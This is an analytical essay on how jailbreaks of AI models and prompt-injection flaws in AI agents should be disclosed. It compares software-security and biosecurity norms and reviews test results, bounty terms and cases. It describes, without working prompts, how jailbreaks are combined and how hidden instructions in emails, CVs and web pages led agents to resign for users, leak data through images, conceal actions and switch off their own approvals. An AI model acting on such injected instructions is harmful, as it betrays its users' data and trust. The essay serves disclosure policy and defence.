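Researchers can now send suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, which includes jailbreaks already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks.

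When Anthropic announced the programme, it didn't say whether finders must sign an NDA, when they may publish, or whether they may warn other companies. These terms matter especially for jailbreaks. If Amazon's technique worked on several companies' models, a finder bound to secrecy by one company couldn't warn the others. The best arrangement would have no NDA, a publication date both sides agree on, and freedom to tell other providers before then.

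Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. This should make officials less likely to first hear of a jailbreak from a competitor or investor. But someone who reports a jailbreak privately to Anthropic because she fears another shutdown can't assume that the government won't find out.

### Whether a score can decide when to publish

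A severity rating is more useful to a provider deciding how urgently to act than to a finder deciding when to publish. The same factor can affect the two decisions in opposite ways, and discoverability is the clearest example.

Suppose the Forum gives two jailbreaks a 2 on each of three measures: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The first has been on a public forum for a month and gets 3 for ease of discovery. The second took a specialist team with expensive computers to find and gets 0. If the final rating is the sum of the four scores, the first gets 9 and the second 6, so the provider should fix the first sooner. But a journalist who describes the first jailbreak tells attackers little that they couldn't look up. If the specialists publish their prompt, they give attackers something new, and the second jailbreak's score rises from 6 to 9.

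A finder could therefore rate the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it had been published. The difference, which is 0 for the first jailbreak and 3 for the second, roughly measures what publication would give attackers. She could also rate a version that explains the weakness but omits the prompt, and might give it a 7. These scores are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, but comparing them is more useful than looking at a single total.

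None of the three scales measures the benefits of publishing, such as how many people could protect themselves once warned, how many other providers would learn to check their own models, or how much honest users would gain. A score also can't measure how long a fix will take. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as more severe when it has no near-term fix, which is right for a provider setting priorities. For someone who finds a jailbreak, the lack of a fix weakens the argument for waiting to publish, although they may still have good reason never to publish the prompt itself.

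Software security has faced a similar problem with CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later methods, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, while SSVC recommends an action based on who is deciding. SSVC seems more promising for disclosure, because a provider, a government and a finder can reasonably respond differently to the same jailbreak.

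Who assigns the rating also matters. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A company that assigned the ratings could silence a finder with a high one if high ratings delayed publication. It would also have reason to choose a low rating if a high one required a quick fix. An outside body that could rerun the tests would be more trustworthy, especially if finders could see its reasoning.

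Ratings are probably most useful for jailbreaks that score low. If independent tests confirm that a jailbreak adds nothing to freely available tools, the finder has little reason to keep it secret for long. She still needs to check what else it unblocks. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, so a jailbreak used to write scam letters to pensioners could do real harm without scoring meaningfully. The Forum's scale also covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that adds nothing for a hacker could rate zero on both scales and still help someone build a weapon.

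## Jailbreaks that could help with weapons of mass harm

Some jailbreaks get a model to answer questions about making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks that someone who finds a working jailbreak of this kind should publish it. People disagree about whether the public should be told it exists, whether rival AI companies may learn how it works, and whether the provider may forbid the finder from ever discussing it. Software security and the life sciences have different norms for handling dangerous knowledge, which lead to different answers to these questions.

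### Why the software custom fits badly

Suppose a researcher publishes a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to release a poison in a railway station. A commuter who reads about the jailbreak can't protect herself, like the pensioners in the earlier example, so the formula's *s*, the share of people who protect themselves once told, is again zero.

Nobody can take the information back either. A provider can block the poison jailbreak, but anyone who has already copied the instructions can keep them, pass them on and, if they are correct, still use them in ten years. Code that exploits a software flaw, by contrast, stops working on any machine whose owner installs the patch.

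The people who could reduce the danger are few and fairly easy to identify. They include the safety teams of AI companies, government laboratories, and suppliers who can refuse suspicious orders for chemicals or DNA. Swire thought that disclosure helps defenders most when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers. Here a researcher can write to most of the defenders individually, so the case for telling everyone is much weaker.

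### How the life sciences handle dangerous research

Biologists call research dual-use if it is done for good ends but could also help somebody cause serious harm. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka studied whether bird flu could start a pandemic by altering it to pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave the detailed methods out of the papers and give them only to people with a legitimate need. Setting up a system to decide who those people were proved difficult. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publication, and both papers appeared that year.

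By the time the board gave its first advice, the altered viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference. This is a good reason to review such work before it starts, and US policy now relies mainly on early review. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a policy dated 20 July 2026, which replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could do society significant harm and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks certain outcomes, such as a more harmful or more transmissible biological agent.

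Research that might fall under the ban can still get funding after extra review by the institution, the government and an independent body. Institutions have to check all their life-science research, including projects already under way, not just work on listed pathogens. If they break the rules, they can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and traces most of its seven categories of research to the Fink Report, an American study from 2004. However, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. The policy gave agencies up to 120 days to issue guidance.

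It has little direct effect on jailbreaks. Wain-Hobson reports that it generally does not apply to purely computational work, though a White House group will monitor research that combines biology and AI. It does not cover someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home with her own money.

AI companies have nevertheless started to borrow parts of the biologists' custom. Anthropic let SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, read the unredacted chemical and biological section of its February 2026 Risk Report. SecureBio then published a review, which it called the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. The review gave readers an outside opinion of the evidence without revealing it, which is roughly what the board had wanted for the flu papers.

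### Information hazards and the two customs compared

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of danger a general name in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several types, of which three are useful here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
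- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. That a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb was once such an idea.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known, because an attacker may not have realised which of many known facts is the useful one.

On this view, someone who finds a jailbreak should consider what harm people could do with each piece of information, regardless of who discovered it or how many people already have it. In software security, finders customarily start with the flaw and consider how long it will take to fix.

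| | Software security | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The finder, usually after negotiating with the vendor | Funders, institutions and government reviewers, sometimes journals |
| When they decide | After someone finds a flaw | Before the work starts, and sometimes again before publication |
| What they withhold | Usually everything at first | Details that would let others repeat the work |
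| For how long | Often 45 to 120 days | No fixed period |
| Who sees the details meanwhile | The vendor and anyone else who must help with the fix | People with a legitimate need |
| What ends the secrecy | A patch or a deadline | A judgement that the benefits outweigh the risk |

Review before the work starts is the part of biology's oversight that transfers worst to jailbreak research. A flu experiment can create a danger that did not exist before, so a committee that stops the experiment also prevents the danger. A jailbreak exploits a weakness that is already in a product with millions of users. If a committee stops one researcher from looking for the weakness, someone with worse intentions can still find it.

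Prior review makes more sense for the step that often follows, when a researcher wants to prove that a jailbreak is serious by collecting a full set of weapon instructions and asking a chemist whether they would work. Doing so leaves a checked recipe on a laptop, which is dangerous. The researcher should get advice first, and preferably leave the work to people who already handle such material.

### Existence, technique and output

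Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish the fact that it exists, the technique behind it, or the dangerous answers it produced. These correspond fairly well to Bostrom's attention, idea and data hazards, and they should be handled differently.

The finder of a jailbreak can follow the custom for software flaws and announce, after a fix or an agreed period, that the model could be made to help with, say, chemical weapons. This carries some risk, because it tells a would-be poisoner which model to try. But governments and business customers can't put pressure on a provider over a weakness they don't know about. The finder should be free to speak once the period ends, even without a fix, because otherwise a provider could prevent disclosure indefinitely by ignoring the report.

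Whether to publish the technique depends largely on its form. A general account of why a safeguard failed helps other companies test their own models, and the finder can reasonably publish it once the affected providers have had time to respond. A working prompt should go only to vetted people, even after the provider has blocked it, because Shen and colleagues found that slight rewording can revive a blocked jailbreak. The same restriction should apply to an account so complete that a reader could write the prompt in an afternoon.

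The dangerous output should be withheld indefinitely and in full, following the biologists' custom for hazardous details. An embargo usually ends once the flaw is fixed, but blocking the jailbreak doesn't make the output any safer. A journalist might want to see the output as proof, but few journalists could tell a working recipe from nonsense. It's better for the person who finds the jailbreak to collect as little as possible, redact what she sends to the provider, and let a specialist vouch for the rest.

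### Whether attackers already know the techniques

Some people who publish jailbreaks say this caution is pointless because criminals already know the techniques. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four flagship models are a good check on that claim, since nearly all the techniques used in the tests came from public sources.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) gathered 67 jailbreak techniques from research papers, code collections and online forums, plus a few of FAR.AI's own. They usually adapted the idea instead of copying the text. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker assembled another 500.

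The researchers then tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it in any area where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests per area and finally on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in an area.

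| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The claim that attackers already know the techniques is only partly true for the two weaker models. The techniques are public, and FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a person could find the ones used in some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. But 94 percent of the random combinations failed to become universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 23 percent of the expert's. The expert had no secret techniques, so the difference came from knowing which ones to combine. Publishing a working prompt lets people without that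 skill use the result.

An attacker who knows last year's prompts may not know one that works today. Timm and colleagues adapted the public techniques because they expected exact copies to work less well, since providers block prompts that circulate widely. The dollar figures also don't include building tools like FAR.AI's, which an attacker would have to do first.

For the two stronger models, the claim looks mostly wrong. None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a published jailbreak that did work on them would probably be new to many attackers. But the tests left out automated methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which a well-equipped attacker might have. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also turn to Grok. The harm from publishing a jailbreak of a strong model therefore depends on how much more that model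 could help an attacker than the weakest model he can get. The tests didn't measure that difference.

They are also weaker evidence about biological weapons than the totals suggest. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every area, unless the biological answers fell short of the three-quarters threshold.

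An automated system judged the answers, and on a sample of 600 it agreed with human judges 89 percent of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high. But both the system and the humans judged whether an answer was specific and usable, not whether it was correct, so a detailed recipe that wouldn't work could count as a success.

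FAR.AI roughly followed the division suggested above when it published its work. It named the weak models and described the families of techniques, but redacted operational details. It gave the companies an unredacted version before release, and offers that version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The ranking shows attackers which models to try first. But it also gives SpaceXAI and Google a public reason to catch up, and Timm and colleagues say that other companies already use the necessary defences.

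### How much a jailbroken model helps

How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on the help it unlocks. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial with 153 novices, run in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. About half the participants could use language models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Everyone attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

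About four novices with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without (6.6 percent). The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a novice with a model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

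This is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if the models had doubled the number of finishers from five to ten, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial also doesn't show how much models help trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step, or how much they help with chemical weapons. And it can't show how much later models help, because they may give better advice and people may have become better at using them.

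Jailbreaking a model may once have made its answers worse, which would have made them somewhat less useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite an earlier paper that found this "jailbreak tax", but also more recent research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

There is some evidence that dangerous people are interested in jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can repair weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. That shows demand for help with conventional weapons, but not that a model has brought the group any closer to a biological one. According to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, anyone who wants to make a bioweapon with AI still faces many obstacles, though one expert in the article warned that the risk could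 be much greater within a year.

Even if today's models give little real help, uncertainty about future models is a reason to withhold a prompt, because it may still work on them. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak dates from September 2025 and still worked on some models released in 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who published a prompt because the 2025 models gave poor help with biology might therefore have helped people misuse later ones.

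### What finders sign to join a biological bounty

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher must first apply, be accepted and sign an NDA, and the company then grades the jailbreak by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

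It's unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. If the participant doesn't, the second company's model could stay open to an attack that the first has already blocked, and an attacker would only have to switch to that model.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much looser terms. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects the pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 shutdown more than the severity of the risks. That may be part of it, but the risks also differ in who is harmed, because the owner of a web server can repair a flaw that a model reveals and nobody can repair a person's lungs.

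The case for strict NDAs is stronger than their critics usually allow, because an NDA takes the decision to publish away from the individual finder. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each release something dangerous, the decision in effect falls to whoever underestimates the danger most. Suppose ten researchers find the same jailbreak, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding that it's safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then about 65 percent.

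The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks also has some justification. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on other companies' models. Someone who is expert in prompts may know nothing about chemistry, and so may not recognise which detail is dangerous. A total ban also avoids arguments over every sentence of a blog post.

An NDA binds only the people who sign it, who are probably the most careful in the field. In an online discussion of OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, one potential participant wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers instead publish on X. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market. If a broad NDA drives away even a few capable finders, more prompts could get out than the NDA keeps secret.

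Broad NDAs also cover too much. Prompts and outputs pose the greatest risk to the public, while the company is embarrassed mostly by the fact that someone broke its safeguards. An agreement that hides all three protects the company's reputation as well as the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one that keeps outputs and full prompts secret but lets finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. It would also let them inform governments and other affected companies. This seems clearly better than the present terms, provided someone with the right expertise checks the general description first.

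### Reporting a jailbreak outside a bounty

A finder who doesn't join a bounty has to rely on ordinary email and personal contacts. Barton-Cooper found his universal jailbreak while producing realistic data to train monitoring systems for a different safety project, when he noticed that the prompt he had written might also get models to give forbidden answers. He got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours and took about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

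He started reporting it that month wherever he could. He heard nothing from SpaceXAI beyond the automated reply. When he tested newer Grok models in 2026, they resisted the jailbreak much better. SpaceXAI hasn't said whether it acted on his email or improved its safeguards for other reasons. He therefore could not know whether his silence was protecting anyone. A two-sentence reply from an engineer, confirming the problem and saying when a fix would arrive, would have told him how long to wait.

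Barton-Cooper published his results and the general families of techniques, all of which other researchers had already described. He withheld the prompt and offered a private report to AI companies and government institutes. Meanwhile, Pliny the Liberator had independently developed a similar jailbreak. This weakens the case for secrecy somewhat, because it shows that more than one person could find the same combination, though it doesn't show that most attackers could.

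Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had a similar experience with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account based on BBC reporting, Mindgard found a jailbreak that got two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and wrote again about a week later. On 12 September it published a blog post about the jailbreak, without the essential details of the method. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

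Mindgard's decision to publish seems reasonable. It waited 47 days, two more than CERT/CC allows a software vendor, and revealed that the jailbreak existed without revealing the method. The reply also suggests that publicity can get a response when private email doesn't, though most finders can't arrange pressure as strong as a call from the BBC.

Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Mindgard's researchers did not establish whether the information would work. FAR.AI's tests did not show that the models' answers were correct either. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests. Both companies could be right, since Mindgard used a jailbreak.

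Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when researchers asked directly and with up to 99.4 percent when they bypassed its safeguards (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

### When anyone can download the model

The Kimi models are open-weight, so people can download and run them on their own computers. Moonshot can add a filter to the version it hosts, which would help with another of Mindgard's worries, that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run programs on the computing resources connected to it. But Moonshot can't change the copies on other people's machines.

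An embargo therefore achieves much less for an open-weight model. Delaying publication still lets Moonshot protect its hosted service, and it may give other companies time to check their models. Saying publicly that the safeguards fail can influence governments and the design of the next model. Publishing the working method has no such benefit, and withholding it at least means attackers have to work it out themselves.

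For these models, reviewing work before it starts, as biologists do, is more useful than any rule about disclosure, because the last chance to prevent misuse comes before the developer releases the files. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed data about cyberattacks from the training material and said that this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. The model still outperformed its predecessor, and nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. In principle, a developer could also remove data about dangerous biology, so that a jailbreak would have no such knowledge to extract.

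Testing before release can also work well for closed models. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and bypassed all the safeguards that operate while the model is answering. OpenAI mitigated the flaw before releasing the model, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Users lost nothing, and attackers could not use that bypass on the public version. FAR.AI planned to share more information after a disclosure period. Independent finders rarely have this opportunity, because they usually first see a model when it is released.

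### A clearinghouse for dangerous jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. Someone who finds a jailbreak would prove their identity and submit it once, at any time of year. Outside specialists would check the model's answers and rate the jailbreak by a common standard. The organisation would then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix.

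Afterwards the finder could publish her work with credit and receive a bounty funded jointly by the AI companies. The organisation would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use CERT/CC as their example, and they see FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, as an early step.

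The proposal combines the better parts of two disclosure practices. Vetted people would see the prompts and outputs, as in the life sciences, and the public would learn after a limited time that the jailbreak exists, as in software security. A chemist at the clearinghouse could judge whether a recipe was dangerous, so the finder wouldn't have to hire one. The finder would also no longer have to rely on a company's safety staff to respond well to the report.

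The clearinghouse would need a common standard for judging safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to tell whether a company's safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare with another's. Until a standard exists, companies could dispute the clearinghouse's ratings as they now dispute FAR.AI's. Joint funding could also give the largest companies influence over the ratings, so a fixed fee would be safer than donations they could withdraw.

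A store of working jailbreaks and weapon recipes checked by specialists would also be an attractive target for spies. Sending a prompt to ten companies creates ten more places it could leak from, and some companies will guard it better than others. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by testing the jailbreak itself and sending the prompt only to companies whose models it had broken. It could keep the dangerous answers in one secure place, or delete them once the specialists had finished checking them.

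Membership would be voluntary, and a company that ignores email from researchers might ignore the clearinghouse too. After the embargo, the clearinghouse could still announce that the company's model had failed and that the company had not replied. This announcement would carry more weight than one from a lone researcher, because outside specialists would have checked the model's answers first.

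## Prompt injection when there is no patch to wait for

The user of an email assistant, unlike the commuter threatened by a poison recipe, can protect herself once warned, so keeping a prompt injection secret denies her that chance. With ordinary software, she would at least get a patch when the embargo ended. Nobody knows how to write a patch that stops prompt injection altogether, so the purpose of an embargo is less clear.

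### Why a model can't reliably ignore hidden instructions

A language model receives instructions and outside text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and only predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter asks a model whether an applicant's CV meets the requirements for a job, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The developer can label the CV as data, but the label is also text in the sequence, and the model may still follow the hidden line.

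The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. It warns against the comparison that many security specialists make between the two attacks. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can train a model to give priority to the real instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks, but all of these try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

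He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. He advises limiting what the model can do, and not using one at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. To find the agent's weaknesses, OpenAI trained another model to attack it by trial and error. The attacking model proposes an injection, sees in a simulator how the agent would reason and act, and revises the injection before using it.

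In one attack it found, an email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users before publishing the attack. Such retraining is worthwhile, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed, so users remain at risk after every update.

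### Defences against attackers who adapt

Tests that replay old injections make defences look better than they are, because a real attacker rewrites an injection that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite failed injections and got past twelve popular defences. According to the summary in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

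People can adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so a real attacker would usually do worse. But a 0.5 percent rate still means one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing.

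In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent asked to look for urgent emails would mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded. Victims who can't see that anything went wrong won't protect themselves unless someone tells them about the danger.

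The newest results come from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built 100 scenarios in which an agent does one task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker injects an instruction to do something unrelated, such as recording a blood pressure reading. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 tries at each scenario. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the most resistant model was Argon itself, which held out in 87 scenarios for the first 150 tries but in only 66 for all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, held out in one each.

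These figures probably exaggerate the danger to customers. The researchers switched off the defences that Google adds outside the model, and an agent may be more likely to record a blood pressure than to send away bank statements. In a smaller test on an older Gemini model with the outside defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. But the results also show that a model can look almost immune until a better attacker comes along. Argon resisted attacks by the three older Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries, and recent Gemini models resist more than 99 percent of the attacks carried over from the human competition.

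*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models with 41,824 attacks, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model more robust, so users cannot count on more capable models to solve the problem. Filters designed for chatbot conversations worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. The most effective single defence was to strengthen the agent's own instructions, though the effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models.

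### The injection, the private data and the outlet

A hidden instruction does little harm unless the agent can reach something valuable and can either send data out or take actions. Willison calls the combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing the agent's access to private data or its way to send data out prevents data theft even if the model obeys the attacker completely.

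In the resignation attack, the injection was the email, and the outlet was the agent's ability to send mail. If ordinary program code had held every message until the user approved its text, the user could have stopped the letter, however persuasive the injection was. OpenAI says that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email. Confirmation protects only users who read what they approve, and someone who approves forty messages a day may not read them all.

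Outlets can be hard to recognise. In May 2026, Willison described a leak in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Only the user received these emails, but they could contain images stored on other websites. When the user opened an email, her computer requested the image, and the request could carry private information to the attacker's server. That information could include links that let anyone download files the user kept in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

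Microsoft could close this outlet by not loading outside images in messages the agent sends, or by requiring approval for those messages too. Both changes would work even if the injection went undetected. A programmer can also test much more conclusively whether an image loads than whether a model will ever obey a hidden instruction.

An embargo makes sense for this kind of repair. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack that extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. The flaw received a CVE number, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time Willison wrote about it. He called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The Copilot Cowork leak came the following year, so fixing one Microsoft product hadn't protected another.

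Giving the model access to less private data also helps. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the user's bank statements. But it also could not look up the company's records to answer a customer's complaint, which may be what the company bought it for.

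### Fifteen reports in fifteen days

In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day on prompt injection in AI tools, most of them for programmers. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen, which cover ten products.

| August | Product | What the attacker could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT | Images loaded from an approved domain where anyone could rent storage |
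| 2 | ChatGPT Codex | Connections to an approved domain where anyone could rent a server |
| 3 | Anthropic's filesystem server | A faulty check on which folders the tool could open |
| 4 | Cursor | Images from outside addresses, embedded in diagrams |
| 5 | Amp | The agent's ability to edit its own settings and allow new commands |
| 6–8 | Devin | Commands, web browsing, images, and a tool that opened the machine to the internet |
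| 9–10 | OpenHands | Web requests that carried away access keys; downloads of malicious programs |
| 11 | Claude Code | Network commands that needed no approval |
| 12 | GitHub Copilot | The agent's ability to edit its own settings and switch off approvals |
| 13–15 | Google Jules | Images, a web-reading tool and unrestricted internet access |

All fifteen attacks begin with text that the attacker supplies, but they are usually dangerous because the system has a way to send data out. The first two also show that a list of approved addresses doesn't protect data if an attacker can receive it at one of them. A developer might approve a cloud company's domain because the company is reputable, without noticing that anyone can become a customer and receive data there.

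Rehberger gave vendors 90 or 120 days. Willison writes that some fixed their products but that an "alarming number" did not. He doesn't count them, so we can't calculate a repair rate from the series. The Amp problem was fixed, according to the report's title. The Cursor flaw and one of the GitHub Copilot flaws have CVE numbers, but that doesn't prove anyone has repaired them. We also can't use the series to estimate what share of AI tools are vulnerable, because Rehberger chose the products himself and published the cases in which he succeeded.

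According to Willison, the vendors who did nothing were mostly those whose tools would become much less useful if they closed the outlet. The table gives this some support. Amp's developers could stop the agent from editing its settings without removing anything most users would miss. An agent like Devin or Jules, by contrast, works on software largely unsupervised, and many programming tasks require it to run commands and download other people's code. A vendor that regards internet access as a feature probably won't change its mind if given another 90 days.

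When a vendor had done nothing, Rehberger explained that he was publishing so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about the risk. The usual reason for a deadline is to push the vendor into writing a patch. Rehberger's reason is better here because it doesn't depend on the vendor doing anything.

### A report closed as a duplicate

The security company Permiso waited only a month before publishing *ChatGPhish* on 29 May 2026. It describes an attack on people who use ChatGPT to summarise a web page from their browser. Hidden instructions on the page could make ChatGPT add a fake security alert to an otherwise accurate summary, with a link chosen by the attacker. The alert could also contain a QR code. Scanning it with a phone would bypass any warnings the user's computer might have given about the address.

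The attack relies mainly on the user trusting ChatGPT and clicking on what it shows her. ChatGPT also loaded outside images automatically, which revealed to the attacker her IP address, some details of her browser and when she had read the summary. That leak is much smaller than the theft of her files, but it resembles the attack on ChatGPT that Rehberger reported the previous August, which also used images to get data out.

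Permiso reported the attack on 29 April. The next day OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the attack from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, with screenshots and clearer steps. That report was first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. A further request to clarify the wider impact followed on 7 May. Permiso's timeline then has no entry until publication.

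When a company marks a report as a duplicate, the finder learns that the company already knows about the problem, but not whether it intends to act on it. The finder also learns that at least one other person had found the same problem, which makes secrecy less valuable. Permiso's decision not to wait 90 days therefore seems defensible, though a final email saying it would publish on the 29th would have been a sensible precaution, and the timeline doesn't list one.

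Printing the hidden instructions word for word is harder to defend. Anyone could paste them into a web page, replace the link and start looking for victims. A screenshot of the fake alert, with the instructions blacked out, would have warned ChatGPT users just as well.

### What an embargo can still achieve

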